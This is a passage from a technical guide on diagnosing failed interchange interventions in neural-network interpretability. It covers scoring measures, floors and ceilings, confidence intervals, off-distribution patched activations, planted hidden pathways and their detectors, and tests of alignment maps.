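A pair is informative only if the predicted output differs from the unpatched base output. With (5,3,6) as the base and (4,4,0) as the source, S is 8 in both and the prediction is 14, so a patch that does nothing passes.

In some datasets, no pair is informative for a particular variable. Muratore and Mathis tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The score for the position of the repeated name was 33.3% with no intervention and 80.1% with their learned subspace. The score for the identity of the repeated name was 100% with no intervention, 99.4% with a random subspace and 99.7% with the learned one, so the identity scores give no evidence about whether the map is right.

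In the most useful pairs, the prediction also differs from the source output. For example, in the original swap from (1,1,0) into (5,3,6), the base gives 14, the source gives 2 and the prediction is 8. A patch that has no effect would fail on such a pair, and so would one that copies the whole source answer. Pairs with equal S are still worth running, but their scores should be reported separately.

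### When the scoring hides a partial effect

IIA usually looks only at the network's top answer, which can hide a large effect. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that 8 and 14 are single tokens and that all other answers are negligible:

| Measure | Unpatched base run | Patched run | Ordinary run on (1,1,6) | Share of the gap closed |
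|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of 8 minus logit of 14 | −4 | −0.5 | 4 | 44% |
| Probability of 8 | 1.8% | 37.8% | 98.2% | 37% |
| Top answer is 8 | no | no | yes | 0% |

If every pair looked like this, IIA would be zero, although the patch closes almost half the gap in logits. The last column is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

where m is the measure and the reference is an ordinary run that gives the predicted answer.

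Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Parts of a transformer add to the logits, so the logit difference can register a contribution too small to change the top answer. Probabilities compress effects near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The same step changes the log-odds by 9.2. A patch that reversed this step could therefore move the network two-thirds of the way from near-certainty to a tie, measured in log-odds, while lowering the probability by only about one percentage point.

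Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that the logit difference can improve when a patch only damages the network, because the damage can lower the original answer's score. With the table's numbers, a patch that made all answers equally likely would bring the difference to 0 and close 50% of the gap, more than the real patch did. The probability of 8 distinguishes the two patches, because the real patch raised it to 37.8%, whereas making all 28 possible sums equally likely would put it under 4%.

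The score also depends on which answers the scorer allows. Muratore and Mathis patched the carry in two-digit addition, where 47+28 gives 75 with the carry and 65 without it. At one layer, the patch scored 46.3% when the model could write any number and 71.3% when the scorer compared only the answers with and without the carry. The patch often moved the carry, but the model wrote a number that was neither of these answers. The lower score is the right test of whether the network outputs what the algorithm predicts, but rejecting the map outright would be premature given the higher score.

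If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 14 and 17 begin with the same token, and a scorer that reads only that token can't distinguish them. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using numbers with different first digits. The paper also shows why it helps to read the outputs that were scored as wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B had to name the larger of two numbers, patching activations from (60,10) into (3,10) made it answer 3, not 60. The activations carried the position of the larger number instead of its value, so a scorer that accepted only 60 would have recorded a failure.

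Changing the format can also cause a failure that no change to the scoring can fix. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with letter labels and then tried digits. When the source prompt used digits, the model's answer followed the source on 92.4–95.8% of pairs if the base prompt used letters, but on only 45.3–49.3% if it used digits too. The model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so the task wasn't the problem. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on the trained subspace alone when the labels are digits.

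### A floor and a ceiling

A floor is the score of a patch that carries no information about the variable. Researchers can measure it by patching nothing, by patching a random subspace of the same size at the same site, and by always giving the most common answer. The highest of these three scores is the safest floor to use. If every base answer is correct and every pair is informative, patching nothing scores zero, but on a yes-or-no task a patch that scrambles the answer can score about 0.5. A randomly initialised network gives another floor, which matters mainly for refitted maps.

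Wu and colleagues use task accuracy as the ceiling. It's only approximate, because a swap can correct an error. On a task where Alpaca's accuracy was 0.85, for example, a simpler high-level model with only the lower-limit variable reached 0.90. Full-vector patches help to locate a variable, but they don't provide a ceiling because they also change information that should stay the same. On a benchmark about facts such as a city's continent, where half the test pairs should keep their answer, Muratore and Mathis list an average of 48% for full-vector patches and 61% for random subspaces in Gemma.

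With both limits, the score becomes

$$\text{adjusted IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Wu and colleagues also tested a high-level model that stores both limits as a single interval. It scored 0.72, against 0.86 for the model with two variables, but its floor was higher, at about 0.60 instead of 0.50. Adjusting for these floors and a ceiling of 0.85 widens the gap, giving scores of 0.48 and 1.03.

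### How many pairs are enough

A score from a few pairs can be low by chance. If k of n independent pairs succeed and p = k/n, the Wilson 95% confidence interval for the true IIA is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 14 successes in 20 pairs, p is 0.70 and z²/n is 0.192. The interval is centred at (0.70+0.096)/1.192 = 0.668 and extends 0.187 on either side.

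| Successes | IIA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.85, a researcher can't tell a useless map from a perfect one using 20 pairs. With 100 informative pairs, they can rule out both. Estimating the score to within about 0.05 takes up to 385 pairs.

These numbers assume independent pairs. 32 inputs can form 992 ordered pairs, but a single unusual input appears in 62 of them, so the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. Muratore and Mathis avoided reuse in their science test by dividing 1,178 questions into 589 separate pairs. When inputs are scarce, one can instead estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related inputs, as Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) do with families of tasks in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*.

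Trying many sites and reporting the best one biases IIA upwards. Choosing the site on one set of pairs and measuring IIA on another removes this bias.

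## Testing whether off-distribution activations caused the failure

Once the code, the task and the scoring are in order, a researcher can test whether the intervention failed because the patched state was off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations that natural runs produce. This requires evidence that the off-distribution state caused the wrong output, because almost every interchange intervention on a transformer produces such a state, including the successful ones.

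### How a swap leaves the natural distribution

Swapping parts of two ordinary states can produce one that never occurs in natural runs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a site has two activations and natural runs fill a disc of radius r around (0,0). One natural run might have the activations (r,0) and another (0,r). Copying the first activation of the first run into the second gives (r,r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural run.

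They also prove which sets of natural activations avoid this problem. A swap always stays inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its individual activations take. Among convex sets, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. DAS can handle a tilted box by learning the rotation that lines it up with the axes, but no rotation helps with a disc because it looks the same from every angle.

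Grant and colleagues then measured three methods on real language models. Mean-difference patching takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs and adds it to an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and the researcher replaces the original with this approximation. They applied both methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third method was the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues had used on Alpaca's price task.

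For each altered vector, they took a natural vector it was supposed to resemble. They compared the two collections by earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one collection must move to turn it into the other. This distance was larger than the natural baseline for all three methods. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because a patched state can be unusual without disrupting the later layers' computation.

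### Measuring how unusual one patched state is

Earth mover's distance compares whole collections of activations, but to compare failed interventions with successful ones, a researcher needs a number for each patched state. Three measures are commonly used for this.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the patched vector to the closest vector from a natural run. It depends on how many natural runs the researcher has stored. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a new natural vector can be far from all the stored ones.

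The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the natural average, relative to how much natural vectors vary in that direction:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average natural vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly the activations vary together. Suppose two activations have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The states (1,1) and (−1,−1) are both typical, each with a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03 from the mean. Copying the second activation of (−1,−1) into (1,1) gives (1,−1), which is at the same Euclidean distance from the mean but has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47. The measure works less well if the natural vectors form separate clusters, because the empty space between the clusters can be close to the overall average.

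The local-PCA distance uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It fits a flat surface through a group of neighbouring natural vectors and measures how far the patched vector is from that surface:

$$D_{\text{PCA}}(h) = \min_i \big\lVert (I-P_i)(h-x_i)\big\rVert$$

The xᵢ are natural vectors, and Pᵢ projects onto the surface fitted around xᵢ. The distance doesn't include movement along the surface, so if the natural vectors lie on a short line segment, a vector on the same line but far beyond the segment's end still gets a distance of zero.

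Whichever measure researchers use, they should compare the patched vectors with natural vectors that were not used to fit it. Measuring at later layers is also useful, because a full-vector patch always looks normal at the patched site.

### Why a large distance can be harmless

Some changes to a later layer's input don't affect its output. If a layer's output depends only on the sum of two activations, adding 2 to one and subtracting 2 from the other leaves the output the same. In general, if a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv=0 has no effect, because W(h+v)=Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to the rest of the network. They call the changes that never affect the network's output the behavioural null-space, and consider divergence in these directions harmless for most claims about what the network computes.

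Divergence can also be harmless in directions that the network does use. Suppose an activation is about 1 on inputs with small numbers and about 5 on inputs with large ones, and a later layer uses only its sign. Copying the 1 into a run with large numbers creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the activation is still positive, so the output stays the same.

Grant and colleagues propose a test for whether a divergence is harmless. It projects the patched vector onto the local natural surface and takes the difference v between the patched vector and its projection. It then adds v to other natural vectors and checks whether the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. If it never does, the test classifies the divergence as harmless.

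Nadaf (2026) describes a simpler rule that doesn't work for failed interventions. It is part of *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers). The library flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance, then classifies each flagged patch as harmless if it has a small effect on the output and pernicious if the effect is large. But a correct swap should often have a large effect. A hidden problem might also cancel the intended effect and leave the base output unchanged, and the rule would classify that patch as harmless.

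Two patches of the same size can also have very different effects. In Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations at two neighbouring token positions, both with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original activations. Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next one recovered −1.4%. General damage from moving the activations a certain distance therefore can't explain the effect, but a component that responds to unnatural activations at only one of the positions still could.

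### A hidden pathway worked by hand

A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs and affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and three ReLU units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is positive. Each answer has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A state.

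| State | Activations | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B₁ after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. However, the B₁ patch does so entirely through u₃, which is zero in every natural run, rather than through either of the units that normally produce an A.

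Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state onto the natural A states and the points between them. For B₁, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0 and the answer is B again. They take this to confirm that the patch worked only because it was off-distribution. But B₂ projects to the same point, so the test also rejects the B₂ patch, which succeeded without u₃. The projected point is the average of A₁ and A₂, which is also an unnatural state, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

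If this network subtracts u₃ instead of adding it, an interchange intervention fails. The network's answers to all four natural inputs stay the same because u₃ is zero on each of them. Suppose the high-level model outputs A if h₁ or h₂ is on. If we copy h₁ from A₁ into A₂, the model predicts A. But the patched state is (1,1,1,0), where the three units output 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the network answers B.

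If we hold u₃ at its natural value of 0, the total becomes 1 and the network gives the predicted answer. The hidden pathway therefore caused the failure. Projection would not have revealed this, because the closest point between A₁ and A₂ is again (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the network still answers B.

A hidden pathway can also affect the output in only some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score increases with a context value v. In natural runs, the network outputs C only if v exceeds 1.25. After the patch on B₁, it outputs C whenever v exceeds 0.75, because u₃ also contributes to C's score. The patched network therefore outputs A at v=0.5 and C at v=1, so a patch that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

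### Training a map to avoid unusual states

One way to reduce the problem is to change how DAS learns its map. For every intervention, Grant and colleagues find natural inputs whose high-level values match those that the swap should produce. In the three-digit task, a swap that should give S=2 and c=6 corresponds to the inputs (0,2,6), (1,1,6) and (2,0,6). They average the activations of such inputs into a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, and penalise DAS if the patched vector ĥ is far from it:

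$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})$$

DAS then minimises its usual loss plus a small multiple of this one. On Alpaca's price task, small multiples reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

They tested a variant that penalises distance only within the subspaces aligned with variables, using a synthetic task with ten classes. Training on this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.999 with the new one. In another experiment, they trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on a different group, and the new loss gave higher IIA on the unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, IIA on the unfamiliar classes was about 0.034 lower for each additional 0.1 of distance during training.

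A researcher can't use these results to determine why an earlier map failed. IIA may rise after retraining with this loss because the new map produces fewer unnatural states or because it uses better directions. Grant and colleagues also note that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway, so it's hard to tell whether a detector works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran about 1.4 million interventions across these models.

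Their two main tasks each had two possible answers. One was to continue phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with the right verb form, and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if the model preferred the source input's answer.

Each planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u^{\top}\tilde x-b)$$

where x̃ is the input to a later layer at the last token and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of uᵀx̃ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, but an intervention can activate it. They planted 24 units at a time and varied where the units sent their output:

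- Silent pathways use new units that change the logits directly.
- Hijacking pathways add input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread that input over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and never push any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen compared the model's output with the planted pathways on and off to find out what the pathways did. They called an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeded only with the pathways on. Their broader label, "pathway-dominated", also covers failures. It applies when the planted pathways supply more than half of the margin by which the model prefers its answer.

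### How Hidden-Pathway Contribution works

Liu and Chen also propose a detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that can be used without knowing where the pathways are. It applies to neurons in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately.

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each group, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of each later neuron's values at the last token.
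2. Carry out the intervention and note the model's answer.
3. Repeat the patched run, but whenever a neuron leaves its natural range for that answer, clamp it to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Measure how much of the margin has disappeared.

With LD for the logit difference between the two answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_{x}\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

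where the median is over natural runs. If the patched run has a logit difference of 3, clamping changes it to −1 and the natural median is 4, HPC is 1. In other words, the clamp removed as much support for the answer as a typical natural run has in total. Harmless divergence gives a score of zero because it doesn't change the later neurons.

Clamping each neuron separately can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, so Liu and Chen tried a version that first projects each layer's activations onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer.

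### Which detectors found the planted pathways

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with the label higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC ranges cover both tasks and all four models. "Visible" means the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, which push single neurons outside their natural ranges.

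| Detector | Successes, visible | Successes, in-range | All interventions, visible | All interventions, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-PCA distance at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.53–0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.47–0.78 |
| Harmlessness test of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 | 0.74–0.95 | 0.55–0.84 |
| HPC with clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.59–0.80 |
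| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.67–0.91 |

Local-PCA distance and nearest-neighbour distance were both often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. On the "he" or "she" task, wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine ones in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can alter the answer after a small change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. A success can therefore depend on a hidden pathway even when the patched state is close to natural ones.

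HPC did much better on visible pathways, though this is partly by design. For silent pathways, clamping switches off the planted units, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test. No detector works reliably on in-range pathways. Local projection reached 0.73–0.85 on them in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's.

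Individual scores can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

The planted pathways also caused problems for patches that were not oversized. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained visible pathways, and the pathways dominated 81–100% of its successes. On the verb task, they dominated at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. The training procedure rewards any direction that produces the right answer, whether or not natural runs use it.

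They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had learned on the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which activations at the site varied most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of cases with visible pathways, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Researchers disagree about how often subspace patches exploit such pathways in ordinary models, but the result suggests that a new map trained after a failure may succeed by exploiting them.

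In GPT-2, Liu and Chen got better results by adding a penalty to DAS training to keep later MLP activations close to those of natural runs with the predicted answer. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they excluded the natural directions again, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. They haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

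### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then looked for the same signs in models without planted pathways by counting successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For full-vector patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen. When only the direction of greatest variation and the direction DAS had already learned were excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1. In these cases, neurons that are active in natural runs had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't check whether the model reached its answer in an unnatural way. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under the same restriction had an HPC above 1.

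The method would have missed many cases. In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The method also checks only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions.

### What carries over to failed interventions

Most of these results are about interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Only the scores for all interventions include failures, and they pool them with successes. HPC's scores of 0.95–1.00 on visible pathways are encouraging, but they don't measure how well HPC would do on failures alone.

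The broader label, "pathway-dominated", can also apply when the pathways didn't cause the failure. Suppose a positive logit difference means success, and the difference is −4 with the planted pathways on and −1 with them off. The pathways supply three-quarters of the margin, so the intervention is pathway-dominated, but it fails either way. A hidden pathway explains the failure only if switching it off produces the predicted answer.

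For a real network, where no switch exists, there are four tests a researcher can try:

| Test | Result that points to the patched state | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare failure rates for near and far patched states | Far states fail more often, even when the prediction and the size of the change are the same | Untested on failures with known causes |
| Find natural runs with the same high-level values | The patched run's later activations resemble neither these runs nor natural runs with the wrong output | Untested on failures with known causes |
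| Clamp later neurons and rerun | The network gives the predicted output | Tested on successes and on mixed sets, but not on failures alone |
| Project the patched vector and rerun | The network gives the predicted output | Tested on steering, but not on failed interchange interventions |

### Comparing near and far patched states

The comparison should keep the predicted output fixed. For example, 30 source inputs have S=2, because (a,b) can be (0,2), (1,1), or (2,0), and c can be any digit. With (5,3,6) as the base input, the high-level model predicts 8 for all of them. If the patched states furthest from natural activations fail much more often than the nearest ones, distance may contribute to the failures.

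Far states could fail more often for other reasons, such as a slightly wrong map. DAS adds RᵀR(h′−h) to the base activations, so if R includes a wrong direction, the amount of unwanted information it copies grows with the difference between the two runs.

Ordinary nonlinearity can also give a large patch a surprising effect, without activating a hidden pathway. Suppose a later layer multiplies two activations. If both go from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. Changing either one alone raises it by only 2, so the remaining 4 comes from their interaction. If both go from 1 to 1.1, the interaction contributes only 0.01. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied interactions between a patched component and the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, they found that these interactions grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the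 component's activations.

To reduce both problems, a researcher can compare patches that change the activations by similar amounts but leave them at different distances from natural states. Equal failure rates would be only weak evidence against the off-distribution explanation, because Liu and Chen's results show that hidden pathways can also be active near natural states.

### Finding natural runs to compare

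The swap from (1,1,0) into (5,3,6) should produce S=2 and c=6, as in an ordinary run on (0,2,6), (1,1,6) or (2,0,6). Comparing the patched run with these three layer by layer shows where it starts to differ from the high-level model's prediction.

A difference alone doesn't show that the patched state is unnatural. For example, if the site carries only b, the patched run also differs from these runs because the network is still using a=5 in the normal way. So it also helps to compare the patched run with natural runs that give the same wrong output. If that output is 6, there are 28 such inputs, including (5,1,0). If the later activations closely match one of these runs, the network is probably computing as usual, and the map or the algorithm is more likely to be wrong. If they match neither group, an unnatural patched state remains a plausible explanation.

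Matching inputs may be rare in an existing dataset, and Grant and colleagues had to generate new ones for Alpaca's price task. Sometimes no matching input exists, as in the small network with the changed sign, where no natural state has both h₁ and h₂ on. Such interventions are better scored separately, because natural runs can't show what the network should do with the combinations they create.

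### Clamping without supplying the answer

When clamping, HPC uses natural ranges for the answer the network gave. This answer matches the high-level model's prediction when an intervention succeeds but not when it fails. After a failure, the researcher must therefore choose which of the two answers to take the ranges from, and the choice can affect the result.

Clamping a patched activation to the range seen in runs with the predicted answer would make the test circular, because the clamping can itself produce that answer. Suppose the predicted answer is "she", but the patched run gives "he". A neuron near the output always has an activation between 0 and 1 when the model answers "he" and between 3 and 5 when it answers "she". In the patched run, its activation is 0.5. Clamping it to the range for "she" raises it to 3, which may be enough to change the answer even if the patch carried no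 information about gender. Projecting onto activations from runs with the predicted answer has the same problem, which gets worse closer to the output.

Clamping to the range for the wrong answer, "he", is safer. It leaves this neuron at 0.5 and generally favours the wrong answer, so if the output still changes to "she", the wrong answer probably depended on unnatural activity. However, the clamp may hold the output at "he" even if a hidden pathway caused the failure. A third option is the range over all natural runs, here 0 to 5, which favours neither answer but corrects fewer unusual values.

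Whichever range the researcher chooses, the same clamp should also be run on three other sets:

- On natural runs, it should leave the output unchanged. If it doesn't, it is damaging ordinary computation.
- On unpatched base runs, it should rarely produce the predicted answer. If it does so as often as it does on failed interventions, it is supplying the answer itself.
- On successful interventions, it should leave most outputs unchanged, unless they also depend on hidden pathways.

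The intervention succeeds only if the network's answer changes to the predicted one, however high HPC is. If clamping moves the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 and the natural median is 4, HPC is 0.375, but the intervention still fails because the difference is still negative. If clamping moves the difference to +1, the network gives the predicted answer. Liu and Chen also warn that later components may compensate for a clamp, which makes its effect harder to interpret.

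### Projecting without using the answer

Another way to avoid circularity is to learn what natural activations look like without any labels. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activation vectors from a language model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into examples that resemble its training data. To make an edited vector more natural while keeping its meaning, they mixed it with an equal proportion of noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps.

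Luo and colleagues used this correction to study why activation steering sometimes fails to make a model write about a chosen concept. The added direction may not represent the concept, or it may push the activations off-distribution. For 500 randomly chosen directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. The researchers conclude that off-distribution activations explain some of the failures.

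The same test would be harder to interpret on a failed interchange intervention. The diffusion model handles each token's vector separately, so it can't repair a mismatch between the site and other positions. It might also remove the new value of S along with the unnatural part of the vector, in which case the intervention would still fail, but for a different reason. Running the correction on successful interventions would show how often it removes S. Even if most of them still succeed, a failure that persists after projection or clamping doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because neither method reliably detects unusual combinations of ordinary values.

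## Testing whether the alignment map is wrong

If an off-distribution state doesn't explain the failure, the next suspect is the alignment map. The high-level model stays fixed for now, and the researcher looks for a different map that makes its predictions correct. There are five ways for the map to be wrong when the algorithm is right:

| Error in the map | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
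| Wrong layer or token | Full-vector patches at every site | The predicted output appears at another site |
| Wrong directions | Retrain DAS from several starts | Another subspace of the same size succeeds on new pairs |
| Too few or too many dimensions | Vary the size of the subspace | Wrong answers resemble the base answer (too few) or the source answer (too many) |
| Several copies of the variable, only one patched | Patch several sites together | The joint patch succeeds where each single patch fails |
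| No linear subspace holds the variable | Try a non-linear map | It succeeds where linear maps fail, although the linear search works on a similar network |

### Scanning sites with full-vector patches

A full-vector patch needs no choice of directions, so it can test the site by itself. Because it copies everything there, the source input should differ from the base only in the target variable. Otherwise the patch may fail just because it also copied something else. For the base input (5,3,6), good sources are (1,1,6) and (2,0,6), which change S to 2 and leave c alone. Adding the earlier source (1,1,0), where c differs too, shows what else the site carries. The high-level model predicts 8 for all three:

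| What the site carries | From (1,1,6) | From (2,0,6) | From (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, added or separate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| a, b and c, or the finished total | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| a alone | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| b alone | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| b and c, added or separate | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| c alone | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| none of them | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In a transformer that reads each digit as a token, no input position contains both a and b. A patch from (1,1,6) can therefore give 8 only after attention has moved information about both to the same position, and a scan over all layers and positions shows where this happens. At the last token of the last layer, the patch always gives 8 because the site holds the finished answer. The most promising sites are those where a patch from (1,1,0) also gives 8.

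A successful full-vector patch shows that information about S passes through the site, but not that it is separable from other variables there. In the second row, S might have its own subspace next to c, or the site might hold only the total. Telling these apart requires a subspace patch.

When the sources change only the target variable, the full-vector score is a useful reference for subspaces at the same site. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) compares the two on tasks that a model must infer from examples in its prompt. Patching the full vector from a clean run into a corrupted run on the same query closed 98.1% of the accuracy gap between the two runs. Patching only a learned 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional vector closed 78.8%. The difference must come from information outside the subspace, so a researcher could try a larger subspace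 or different directions.

If patching the full vector fails, patching a subspace at the same site is unlikely to do better. A subspace patch could still succeed if the rest of the vector cancels the subspace's effect in the full patch, but that success would need extra checks for a hidden pathway.

Changing only the target variable can take care. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in additions that the language model Olmo-3-7B writes out step by step. The paired problems had different carries into one column but the same answer digit in the column before it. A two-digit version would be 32+12=44 and 57+17=74. Both answers end in 4, but only the second addition carries a 1, so copying the carry into the first should change 44 to 54. Dalton tried full-vector patches at 31 layer boundaries, over spans of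 one, two and eight tokens. The main setting chosen from this scan patched eight tokens at layer 27, and on 64 new pairs it never produced the complete predicted answer.

### Changing the size and directions of the subspace

Once a scan has found a promising site, the wrong answers help to set the size of the subspace. In the swap from (1,1,0) into (5,3,6), a subspace that is too small copies only part of S and leaves the output at 14 or between 14 and the predicted 8. A subspace that is too large also copies c and moves the output towards the source answer, 2.

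With DAS, finding a good number of dimensions takes what *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) calls a manual search. The results of Geiger and colleagues show why this search should come after the site scan. In their network with 16 units per layer, which judged whether two pairs of objects match, larger subspaces helped at the first layer but barely at the others:

| Subspace size | IIA at layer 1 | IIA at layer 2 | IIA at layer 3 |
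|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

BERT showed the same pattern when aligned with a causal model that had one variable for negation and one for entailment between two words. Going from 64 to 256 dimensions raised IIA from 0.96 to 1.00 at layer 9, but only from 0.65 to 0.67 at layer 7. It lowered IIA from 0.91 to 0.86 at layer 11.

A low score can also mean that gradient descent got stuck. Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation from three random starts and reported the best result. It's worth comparing the subspaces from different starts as well as their scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the matrices for two learned subspaces of k dimensions, their overlap is

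$$\frac{\lVert R_1R_2^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of R₁R₂ᵀ. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in a space of d dimensions. If several starts find nearly the same subspace and it scores badly every time, further restarts probably won't help. If the subspaces and their scores differ widely, the search is unreliable and needs more starts, more training pairs or different settings. As with sites, the researcher should pick the best start on separate pairs.

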